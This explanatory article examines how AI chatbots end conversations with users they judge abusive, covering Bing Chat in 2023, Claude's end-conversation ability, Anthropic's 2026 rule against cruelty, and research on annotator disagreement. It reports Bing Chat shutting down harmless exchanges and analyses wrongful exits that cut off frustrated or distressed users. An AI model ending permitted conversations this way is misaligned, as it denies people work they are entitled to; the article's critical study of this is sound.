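# Bias and inconsistency when AI models judge that a user is abusive

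## How an AI model ends a conversation

Some AI chatbots can end a conversation themselves, which prevents the user from sending new messages in that thread. This is called a model-initiated exit, or exit for short. Microsoft's Bing Chat cut users off in a similar way in 2023. Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability in August 2025. Since November 2026, exits have been the company's main way of enforcing a rule against cruelty toward its models.

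An exit for cruelty depends on an abuse judgment, which is a model's decision, stated or implied by its action, that a user is treating it abusively. This judgment can be wrong. The model may mistake a blunt complaint for an insult, react differently to the same message on two occasions, or misread some groups of users more often than others. A wrongful exit is one from a conversation that the provider's own rule does not count as abusive. The number of wrongful exits and which users they affect depend partly on how the exit works and what must happen before the model may use it.

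### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, for limited testing in early 2023, and its quarrelsome replies soon made the news. Fortune (2023) described an exchange in which the chatbot gave the year as 2022, while the user, who had checked a phone calendar, correctly insisted that it was 2023. Bing's replies accused the user of wasting its time and recommended starting a new conversation "with a better attitude". The chatbot only told the user to leave and did not end the conversation itself, but the exchange is an early case of a model treating an accurate correction as bad behaviour.

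Bing's strange replies came mostly in long sessions, so Microsoft limited users to five messages per session and 50 per day, as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). It soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 chats per day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Fixes The Bing AI Chat "Something Went Wrong" Issue*. Such limits apply to all users, regardless of what they write.

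Other endings did seem to depend on content. In February 2023, a Bloomberg reporter thanked the chatbot for being cheerful, then clicked a follow-up question that Bing had suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Bing displayed a stock apology and a statement that it preferred not to continue. When the reporter asked whether the question had been a mistake, Bing returned several blank responses, according to the reprint in The Business Standard, *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’*. On Microsoft's forum, DaleRoss (2023) complained in *Conversation Stoppers* that a request to explain "the new Bing Chat feature" had ended the conversation and used up one of the session's turns.

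Complaints continued in August. Windows Latest's *Bing Chat downgrade* (2023) reported a spike in the same apology over a few days. In one case, Bing Chat gave it in reply to "Bard is better than you", a reference to Google's rival chatbot. The interface then offered ready-made replies to click, including "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to offend you".

None of these messages is abusive by any ordinary standard, so the complaint that Bing ended conversations too often looks fair. The size of the problem is unclear, because people write about the endings that surprise them and Windows Latest gave no counts. The cause is also unclear, because a user who sees only a stock apology cannot tell whether the model chose to stop or a separate filter reacted to a phrase. A shutdown over the words "Bing Chat" looks more like a filter's reaction than a judgment that the user was abusive.

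### The ability Anthropic gave Claude

The main account of Claude's ability to end conversations is Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), published on 15 August. Anthropic developed the ability mainly as part of its research on AI welfare, the question of whether an AI system could have interests that people ought to take into account. It said it was "highly uncertain" about this and described exits as a precaution with little downside in case the answer is yes.

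The precaution drew on tests that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4. The model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks and showed a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it also tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. Most of this behaviour appeared when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. Anthropic's examples are all requests for sexual content involving minors or for information that would enable large-scale violence. Its general description also covers abuse, but it gives no example of a user who merely insults the model, so the published evidence is thinnest for cases where the model has to judge tone and intent.

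In outline, the path from a message to an exit runs like this:

1. The user sends a message. The model receives it together with the earlier messages in the thread, so it responds to a history and not to a single line.
2. If the model takes the message for abuse or for a harmful request, it refuses or tries to turn the conversation toward something useful.
3. The user persists. Anthropic permits an exit only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed and no hope of a productive interaction remains.
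4. An exception applies if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic directs Claude not to use the ability in such cases.
5. Otherwise the model may call what Anthropic labels the end conversation tool. A tool, in this sense, is an action that the surrounding software carries out when the model requests it. The software then closes the thread.

A user can also ask Claude to end the chat. In Anthropic's example, Claude first warns that this is permanent and asks the user to confirm.

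The model itself judges whether the user's words are abusive, whether redirection has failed, and whether the person is in danger. Anthropic's announcement mentions no human who checks the decision before it takes effect. The last-resort condition protects against a single mistake, because one misread word should not be enough to end a conversation, but it protects much less well against a repeated misreading. If the model mistakes a person's normal way of writing for hostility, every further message in the same style looks like more abuse, and each failed redirection seems to confirm the hostility.

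The immediate effect on the user is modest, since the account's other conversations stay open and the user can start a new chat at once. So that users don't lose a long conversation, Anthropic also lets them edit and retry an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the ended thread. It invites feedback on surprising exits through buttons in the interface.

### Blocks and suspensions

A block by an outside classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and runs alongside the model, can also look to the user as if the model has ended the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes "real-time safeguards" that may block or limit certain outputs, and adds that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The model may have been willing to answer, so a block is not evidence of how the model judged the user.

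Anthropic can also suspend a user, which blocks all of the user's access, whereas an exit by the model closes only one conversation. The company's Safeguards Team monitors use of its products, and if the company suspects a breach of the policy, it may warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the one in the September 2025 version of the policy, which Rijo (2026) compared with the newer text in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Under the September 2025 version, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation.

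These differences make it hard to count how often a model ends a conversation because it judged the user abusive. Complaints that "Claude cut me off" could include blocks and suspensions as well as exits. Even a list of only exits would mix those that users asked for, those that followed persistent harmful requests, and those based on a judgment of abuse.

### The 2026 rule against cruelty

During the first fourteen months that Claude could end conversations, Anthropic had no specific rule against mistreating the model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced one on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. The rule forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It is the last of nine items under a heading on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct; the others cover matters such as the promotion of suicide, nonconsensual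 intimate images, and harassment. Anthropic limited the ban to extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", as quoted in CBS News's *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), and excluded ordinary frustration and model testing.

The first public question was whether people would lose their accounts. Jane Manchun Wong posted a screenshot of the new rule on X and remarked that Anthropic might start banning people for bullying Claude. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that a member of Anthropic's developer account team replied that exits would remain the primary way of handling such behaviour. *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026) includes the same statement from the company and lists the products concerned as Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and Claude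 Code, the programming tool. Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders might also face bans, though its general powers under the policy are wide enough to allow them.

Anthropic introduced ending a conversation as a way out for the model. With the rule against cruelty in force, it is now also the main sanction against the user. Anthropic has set no precise threshold for prohibited cruelty, as Tech Times UK points out, so in practice the model applies the rule case by case.

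The rule also applies more widely than the exits do. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including people who use Claude inside another company's software, while the statement on enforcement covers only Claude.ai and Claude Code. The addition of Claude Code is significant because the 2025 announcement covered only consumer chat interfaces. Programmers swear at broken code, and a Claude Code session may hold hours of work. The option to edit an earlier message and branch off was introduced for the chat version and may not work the same way in Claude Code.

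It is less certain which models can now end a chat. The 2025 announcement names Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Later accounts, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), name the two products but refer only to "Claude" in general, so they do not establish that every current Claude model has the ability. Microsoft and Anthropic are prominent in this history, but other companies' chatbots may have a similar feature.

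### Rare exits and wrongful exits

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that exits would occur only in extreme edge cases and that "the vast majority of users" would never notice the feature. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, observed that Anthropic had published no exit frequency, either in 2025 or with the new policy, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Exit rates from laboratory tests cannot be used to check it either, because they depend on which conversations the testers chose.

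At least one report fits a cautious design. In *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a writer for The Decoder describes trying to get the model to end a conversation, but it "just kept chatting". One attempt proves little, and it is not clear that the model made an error, because a journalist testing a feature is not obviously an abusive user.

Describing such errors takes a few standard terms. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the model judges abusive. A false negative is an abusive conversation that it fails to recognise. The base rate is the share of all conversations that really are abusive under the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 100,000 conversations with a model and that 100 of them are abusive, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the model ends every conversation it judges abusive:

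| | Model ends the conversation | Model lets it continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Not abusive | 100 (false positives) | 99,800 | 99,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-abusive conversations that the model judges abusive, here 100 out of 99,900, or about 0.1%. Even at this low rate, more than half of the 190 conversations the model ended were harmless, because harmless conversations far outnumber abusive ones. If 1,000 of the conversations had been abusive and the model's error rates had stayed the same, it would have ended 900 abusive conversations and about 99 harmless ones, so only about one in ten exits would have been wrongful.

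The rarity of exits is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy. In the first version of the example, 99.8% of conversations continue uninterrupted, which is consistent with a promise that the vast majority of users will never notice, yet most of the people the model cuts off have not broken the rule. Whether Claude's real exits are similar depends on the base rate and the false positive rate in live use. Anthropic has not published the exit counts needed to begin estimating them.

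## What counts as abusing an AI model

Counting wrongful exits requires first settling which conversations Anthropic's rule treats as abusive. The one-line rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" without defining any of these terms. To apply it, a model has to infer whether the user's behaviour is persistent, whether the user has a reason for it, whether it is hostile, and whether it is directed at the model.

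### The wording of the rule

"Sustained" excludes a single outburst but doesn't specify how much repetition is enough, or over what period. Five insults in ten messages look sustained, while five scattered through a 300-message programming session look more like occasional frustration. If a user opens ten new chats and leaves one vicious message in each, the behaviour is sustained, but a model with access only to the current chat has just one insult to judge.

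"Needless" is probably the hardest word to apply, because it depends on the user's reasons, which users rarely state. Anthropic's announcement explained it as cruelty "with no discernible purpose", but cruelty can have a purpose and still be needless. For example, a user might threaten and belittle a model in the belief that it will then work harder. That cruelty has a clear purpose, so it seems to be allowed under the announcement's explanation, but the rule itself seems to forbid it because good code doesn't require cruelty. The example is plausible, since Tech Times UK illustrates its article with a Reddit post about a "digital whip" that someone made to get Claude to work faster, though that may well have been a joke. "Discernible" also makes the verdict depend on what the model can make out, so a user who has a good reason but doesn't explain it is worse off than one who does.

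"Abusive or cruel" covers hostility. People often recognise abusive speech by its form, such as insults, threats and slurs, but cruelty has more to do with attitude, and a person can be cruel in civil language. When the target is human, a judge can also look at the effect, since the victim can report being hurt. That evidence is mostly missing when the target is an AI model. Anthropic has not established that Claude is conscious or can suffer, as Tech Times UK points out, so the judgment has to rest on what the user does and seems to intend. Sood describes the rule as a measure against extreme and deliberate abuse, so the model also has to infer from text whether the abuse is deliberate.

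The phrase "toward our models" specifies the target of the abuse. In most online abuse, a name, username or pronoun identifies the target. In a chat with a model, though, "you" may refer to the model, a character the model is playing, or the recipient of an email the user has pasted in.

According to CBS News, Anthropic's announcement exempts pushback and dark creative themes as well as frustration and model testing. Tech Times UK describes pushback as challenging the model's responses and links the testing exemption to research. The exemptions give limited protection, partly because the announcement refers to "common versions of user frustration", which implies that some uncommon version could still break the rule. The policy section that contains the rule also has no exemptions, although Anthropic writes exceptions into other parts of the policy, such as one for authorised security research.

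### Swearing, harmful requests and harassment of other people

The rule does not mention swearing, and it exempts frustration, but some readers have taken it as a ban on bad language. In December 2026, *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, an article on the website of the US radio station NEWStalk 870, said that Anthropic was warning users not to swear at their chatbot. A model could misread the rule in the same way. Survey research on abusive language has long distinguished swearing from abuse. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), for example, puts undirected profanity and indecent language in a separate category from speech that attacks a person or group.

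Repeated requests for harmful content are a different ground for ending a conversation. Roth's Verge article on the 2025 feature, *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*, lists harmful and abusive interactions separately in its headline. Claude may therefore end a chat with a user who politely asks twenty times how to build a bomb, even though the user has done nothing cruel to the model.

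Anthropic's policy treats harassment of a third person separately from cruelty toward models. One item forbids using Anthropic's products to shame, humiliate, bully or harass individuals, and another forbids coordinating harassment. Someone who politely asks Claude for a series of humiliating messages to send to a former partner breaks the first of these rules, but not the rule on cruelty toward models, because the victim is the former partner.

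### Why a score for offensive language is not enough

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for how rude, hateful or offensive it is. Even a very high score doesn't establish that the text is abusive. Researchers worked out the main reason for this in the case of abuse between people, well before chatbots could end conversations.

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, were trying to bring order to a field in which different teams labelled similar messages as hate speech, cyberbullying, personal attacks or merely offensive language. They argued that most of the differences come down to two questions. Is the abuse directed at a specific individual or entity, or at a general group? And is it explicit, meaning unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, or implicit, so that a reader needs context to see it? Applied to a chatbot, with invented examples,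 the typology looks like this:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at this model | "You are a worthless pile of code." | "How brave of you to keep trying." |
| General, about AI | "All chatbots are garbage." | "I remember when things that talked had something to say." |

Anthropic's rule applies to the top row. General contempt for AI is an opinion, but a user who repeats it to a chatbot for an hour may well be directing it at that chatbot.

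Offensive-language scores work best in the top left cell, which covers directed and explicit abuse. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, describes this kind of abuse as relatively straightforward for both humans and machines to detect, and implicit or generalised abuse as much harder. Waseem and colleagues include an example that praises someone's breathtaking intelligence, which reads as a compliment until the reader learns that it was a sarcastic reply to a beauty pageant contestant who had given a poor answer. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) keeps the same distinction and gives an example that contains no rude words: "Someone of your background must find this task challenging".

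The share of abuse that is implicit varies widely between datasets. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) compares two collections of abusive messages about COVID-19. A message counted as explicit if it contained profanity, insult or rudeness recognisable as abusive without any knowledge of the pandemic. In one collection, 85% of the abusive messages examined were explicit, and in the other only 8% were. A filter for offensive words would catch most of the abuse in the first collection and almost none in the second. No comparable figure exists for cruelty toward Claude, so it is hard to say which collection such cruelty resembles.

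Offensive words also appear where there is no abuse. Waseem and colleagues thought dictionaries of such words could help to find explicit abuse, but warned against relying on them alone, because people also use the words colloquially, as do victims of abuse. A score for a single message also doesn't show why the user wrote it or whether they have written similar messages before.

Waseem and colleagues cite a cyberbullying study in which annotators, the people who label texts for research, agreed 93% of the time. They suggest that agreement was high because bullying has a specific victim, so annotators can ask whether the words attack that person. Cyberbullying is typically defined as an intentionally harmful and usually repeated attack on a victim, which is quite close to Anthropic's rule. This suggests that cruelty toward a model should be easier to judge than hate speech. But the definition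 of cyberbullying has no counterpart to "needless" in Anthropic's rule, so annotators of bullying do not have to decide whether the attack was part of research.

A current language model uses far more context than the keyword systems of 2017. It can follow sarcasm and remember what happened forty messages ago, so it avoids some of the errors that word lists made. But it still has no access to a purpose that the user never wrote down.

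### Six invented conversations

The invented conversations below make the rule's wording easier to assess. Each lasts an hour, so repetition does not distinguish them. The last column gives the most natural reading of the rule and its exemptions for each case.

| Conversation | Offensive words | Visible purpose | Hostile to the model | Abuse under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer curses a broken build | Many | Fixing the build | Partly | No |
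| A user trades friendly insults | Some | Fun | No | No |
| A novelist writes a torture scene | Many | Fiction | No | No |
| A red-teamer attacks the model | Many | Testing, if disclosed | In appearance | No |
| A user calmly degrades the model | None | None | Yes | Probably yes |
| A person in distress shouts | Many | Getting help | In tone | No |

A toxicity classifier would rank these conversations almost exactly backwards, because the only one the rule seems to forbid contains no offensive words.

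A programmer's build, the step that turns source code into a working program, fails for the ninth time, and the programmer writes to the model, "Fix it, you useless fucking thing." The insult is explicit and, read literally, directed at the model. It is also an ordinary expression of frustration, and the cause is in the error log. A sensible check is whether the insults stop once the build works. If they do, they were about the build, but if they go on for another hour, frustration no longer explains them.

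A model may mistake friendly insults for abuse. Suppose a user planning a holiday with Claude calls it "you daft toaster" throughout, but thanks it for each suggestion and laughs at its replies. Anthropic's list of exemptions doesn't mention banter, so the only reason this isn't abuse is that the insults aren't hostile. Claude has to infer that from the thanks and the laughter, without hearing the user's voice or seeing their face. The inference is harder because teasing that is affectionate in one place can be rude in another.

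To write the torture scene, a novelist asks Claude to play a prisoner and writes the interrogator's lines. The threats are vivid and all in the second person, so a judge that identifies the target by looking for "you" will wrongly pick Claude instead of the prisoner. The exemption for dark creative themes in Anthropic's policy fits this case well. The policy also forbids promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence, so a scene could still break the rules for reasons unrelated to the model. The case is harder to judge when the plot and setting gradually disappear and only the degradation of "you" remains. By then the fiction has become a pretext, but there may be no single message at which that happened.

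Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might send Claude forty variations of insult and threat to see whether it does something it shouldn't. The policy exempts testing from its rule against cruelty, but it separately forbids deliberately bypassing Claude's guardrails without Anthropic's prior authorisation, including by jailbreaking (tricking a model into producing harmful outputs). A session that is exempt from the first rule can therefore still violate the second. Announcing the test doesn't help much in telling testers from bullies, because a bully can also type "this is a test". It may also spoil the test, since a model may behave differently when told it is being tested.

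In the calm case, a user politely asks Claude to list reasons why nobody would miss it, thanks it, and requests a more sincere version. When Claude suggests doing something else, the user courteously declines and keeps asking. The abuse is implicit, directed and sustained, and it has no visible purpose. Of the six cases, this is the best candidate for a justified exit, but the verdict isn't certain. Research is exempt, and somebody informally studying how Claude describes itself could produce an identical transcript without ever stating that purpose.

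In the last of the six conversations, a person types in capitals that Claude is useless, that it never listens and that nobody listens. The person wants help and is angry at not getting it. Twenty such messages are explicit, directed and sustained, and a judge who considered only those features would call them abuse. The exception for users at imminent risk covers people who mention self-harm, but many people in a bad state never do. They are protected only if the model recognises the shouting as frustration. Mistaking it for abuse could harm the user more than any other mistake possible in these six cases.

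### How often people swear at chatbots

One in three US users swore at or insulted a chatbot in the past year, according to *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a news article from Taiwan. The figure comes from an analysis that Searchable, a commercial firm, published in November 2026. The analysis covered millions of anonymised messages that US users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other services between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870 quotes the firm as saying that 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans typed or said to chatbots were derogatory.

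Searchable attributed 52% of the hostile messages to chatbots that failed to follow instructions, gave wrong or made-up answers, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after a chatbot refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. If those figures are roughly right, at least three in five hostile messages look like the frustration and pushback that Anthropic exempts. 葉 does not break down the rest.

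Users who insulted the chatbot got their problem solved 24% of the time, compared with 35% for those who did not. Harder problems are more likely both to stay unsolved and to make users swear, so this comparison can't establish that rudeness makes chatbots less helpful.

These numbers call for some caution. Neither news account explains how Searchable obtained private messages from rival companies' services, how it knew the age and sex of the people who wrote them, or how it decided what had provoked each message. The firm's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, publicly supports Anthropic's new rule. Searchable also counted only swear words and slurs, which is a weak measure of cruelty because it would include the cursing programmer and miss the calm user.

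Other surveys give very different totals. In an undated survey of 2,000 people, Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai*, only 7% described themselves as sometimes impolite to AI, for example by swearing or being abrupt. Williams's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that a survey by the company Tidio found most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once. The difference in questions explains much of the gap. Tidio's figure includes anyone who had sworn even once, whereas Talker Research asked people to choose a description of their general manner, and few people choose "impolite".

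Even Searchable's figure of one in three is far too high for swearing to identify the "extreme cases" that Anthropic has in mind. A model that treated swearing as the sign of cruelty would end conversations with a large share of its users, and it would cut off some groups more than others. In Searchable's data, men used 33% more derogatory language than women, people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, and the rate in Nevada was twice that in New Jersey. The model could apply the same standard to everyone and still wrongly cut off more men than women.

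## Why people disagree about what is abusive

The verdicts on the six invented conversations follow one reading of Anthropic's rule, and careful readers could dispute several of them. Such disputes affect any count of wrongful exits, because researchers check a model's abuse judgments by comparing them with human ones. When people disagree about a conversation, the result depends on whom the researchers ask.

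### From human labels to classifiers

To build a toxicity classifier, researchers usually collect messages, write labeling guidelines, and have several annotators label each message. Most projects use only three to five annotators per item, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023). The researchers then combine the labels into a single "gold label", typically by majority vote, and train the classifier to reproduce it. Combining the labels hides disagreement, so a message that all three annotators called abusive gets the same label as one that only two of them did.

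A chatbot such as Claude learns from much more varied material than one labelled dataset. But researchers still need human labels to test its abuse judgments, so they also have to decide what to do when labellers disagree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of messages to which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will mostly agree, whether or not they read carefully. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

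α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that researchers observe and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect if chance had produced the labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same ten messages. They agree that two are abusive and six are not, and they disagree on the other two. Raw agreement is 80%, so Dₒ is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 6 are "abusive" and 14 are "not abusive". The chance that two of those labels drawn at random would differ is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19), or about 0.44, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55.

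Krippendorff gives an example with the same mix of labels, 6 of one kind and 14 of the other, but his two observers disagree on four of ten items instead of two. They still agree on 60% of the items, but alpha falls to 0.095, barely above chance.

The correction matters most when abuse is rare. Suppose two reviewers read 100 conversations, agree that one is abusive and 97 are not, and disagree on two, with each reviewer again calling one of the two abusive. They agree on 98% of the conversations, but alpha is only about 0.49. A company that reported 98% agreement among its reviewers would show very little about whether they can recognise abuse. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

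### Abuse aimed at chatbots

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied what real users had said to three older chatbots, whereas most research on abusive language concerns what people write to each other. The chatbots were Alana v2, a voice chatbot built for an Amazon competition; CarbonBot, which tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights; and a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist.

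Eight students of gender studies and sociology, aged 19 to 21, labelled the messages. At least three of them rated each message, and they could also read the chatbot's previous turn and the exchange before it. The scale ran from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −1 (impolite but still conversational), −2 (insulting or aggressive) and −3 (strongly abusive, including incitement to hatred or violence). The students also recorded the type of abuse, its target, and whether it was explicit or implicit.

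The final dataset contains 20,710 ratings of 6,837 messages. At least one annotator gave a negative score to 27% of the messages. The researchers used lists of offensive words to choose messages from two of the chatbots, so the 27% figure doesn't show how common such messages are in general. They labelled everything that users wrote to CarbonBot, and only 6.7% of those ratings were negative. Across the whole dataset, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot.

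The annotators later relabelled a tenth of the data, and the researchers checked whether each person agreed with their own earlier labels using Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance.

| Question | Alpha between annotators | Kappa for the same annotator, twice |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or not? | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| How severe? | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Who is the target? | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Explicit or implicit? | 0.26 | 0.72 |

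Agreement on whether something is abusive is just high enough to support tentative conclusions. Agreement on severity is much lower, and severity matters most for a rule that Anthropic limits to extreme cases. The yes-or-no comparison counts even the mildest score, −1, as abuse, although that score means "impolite but still conversational", which is far milder than the cruelty the rule describes. More than half of the insults to a chatbot's intelligence received a −1.

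ConvAbuse's annotators probably agreed more than a more varied group would have, because they were close in age and had similar training, and seven of the eight were white. But they saw only a fragment of each conversation and could not judge whether the abuse was sustained. A reviewer with the whole transcript might find the task easier.

The annotators also had to imagine who was writing. In discussions, they said they generally assumed the user was a white, heterosexual man unless the conversation suggested otherwise. This assumption could change how an annotator interprets a teasing or sexual remark, and the user has no way of knowing about it.

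### How identity and beliefs affect ratings

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 2021) recruited 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The researchers chose more of the comments that were likely to divide people, so agreement would be higher for ordinary posts.

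Participants who agreed that a comment was toxic rarely agreed on why. When all five considered a comment toxic, they chose identical categories for it, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time.

Some traits made people more or less likely to call a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant:

| Trait | Compared with | Odds of calling a comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
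| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 times |

Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. If someone would otherwise flag 30% of comments, multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises that to about 41%. The difference is real, but the groups still overlap a lot.

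Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, or between conservatives and liberals. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) separated different kinds of offensive text and found that politics did matter. In the first study, 641 US participants rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In the second, 173 participants rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

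The strongest results were for posts prejudiced against Black people. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse relationship). Those who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more offensive (0.45). Conservatives rated them as less offensive than liberals did (−0.37).

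The political difference was reversed for posts that merely contained swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Conservatives found these posts somewhat more offensive (0.17), as did people with traditional values (0.25). In the second study, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Opposite tendencies like these could cancel out in an average over all kinds of comments, which may be why Kumar and colleagues saw no overall gap between conservatives and liberals.

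The posts about nothing worse than mosquito bites resemble the programmer cursing a broken build, so the correlations for swearing are probably more relevant to exits. These correlations are weak. Traditional values account for only about 6% of the variation in ratings, a figure that comes from squaring the correlation. An annotator's outlook is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular swear word, although a panel drawn entirely from one side would still be somewhat stricter or more lenient.

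The DICES dataset comes closer to chatbot use, because its raters read conversations. Aroyo and colleagues took 350 short chats in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and had 123 US raters judge all of them. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments per chat. Of these, 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A company expert also labelled each chat and disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases, nearly all of which the expert called "unsafe" and the crowd "safe".

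DICES raters judged the chatbot's last reply, not the user's behaviour, so the figures don't tell us how often people disagree about whether a user is abusive. They show that the majority view among about a hundred people can differ from the view of the specialists who write a company's guidelines. A second part of the dataset adds raters from India, whose standards may differ from those of US raters.

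### Carelessness, ambiguity and different standards

Two annotators can disagree because one was careless, because the text is ambiguous, or because they hold different standards. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a dataset that records only the labels does not show which cause applies.

To find careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Inconsistency is another sign of carelessness, since a person who clicks at random will not repeat their own answers a few weeks later. The ConvAbuse annotators mostly repeated their answers, with a kappa of 0.89 on whether a message was abusive, compared with an alpha of 0.69 between different annotators. Kappa and alpha are different statistics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement.

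People sometimes disagree because a text is ambiguous. In ConvAbuse, annotators disagreed about "wtf", which can be an attack or an expression of surprise. They also disagreed about whether "are you stupid" is explicit abuse or, because it is phrased as a question, something milder. More context may settle such cases, and a chatbot, unlike an annotator, can also ask users what they meant.

The question annotators are asked can also be ambiguous. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, includes a version of the DICES question in which raters judge whether a reply is unsafe "for any reason", from violence to stereotypes to false claims. Two raters who answer differently may have had different dangers in mind.

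Two people can read a text carefully, understand it in the same way, and still disagree about whether it is abusive because their standards differ. In ConvAbuse, some annotators regarded all sexual harassment as sexist by definition and others did not. More context would not have resolved that disagreement. Similarly, when annotators labelled abuse as explicit or implicit, they were fairly consistent with themselves (0.72) but hardly agreed with each other (0.26).

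These causes are hard to separate, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere differences from noise needs more work. One promising method is to ask annotators for their reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. The annotators then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. A label with an invalid explanation is probably a mistake, while conflicting labels with valid explanations show real disagreement. The same procedure could work for abuse judgments, although it would take more effort than collecting labels alone.

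### Predicting individual annotators

Some researchers now train models to predict how opinions will divide, or how a particular person will answer, instead of predicting a single gold label. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a contest on both tasks with 15 teams. The contest covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, so its results apply to abuse only by analogy.

In the winning system, examples of a person's past ratings greatly improved the predictions, while information such as age and gender had a negligible effect. Another team, using a different kind of model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. The winning team's result is consistent with the US survey, in which groups overlapped heavily and a person's group was a poor guide to their own judgments. But every annotator in the contest's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not test how well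 these systems would predict the ratings of someone new.

Models that predict individual annotators' ratings work less well for people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets, including ConvAbuse and the posts from Sap and colleagues. Prediction errors were modestly but clearly larger for annotators who disagreed with others more often. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference, which suggests that collecting more data from dissenters may not help much.

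Lowmanstone and colleagues therefore recommend that dataset creators who want accurate predictions write guidelines that increase agreement. The study is correlational, so it can't establish that such guidelines would improve predictions. Guidelines can also produce agreement by requiring dissenters to apply someone else's standard, which makes labels easier to predict without making them fairer.

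### Majority votes and the need for one decision

Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of messages, independently of one another, the majority label is wrong on only about 3%.

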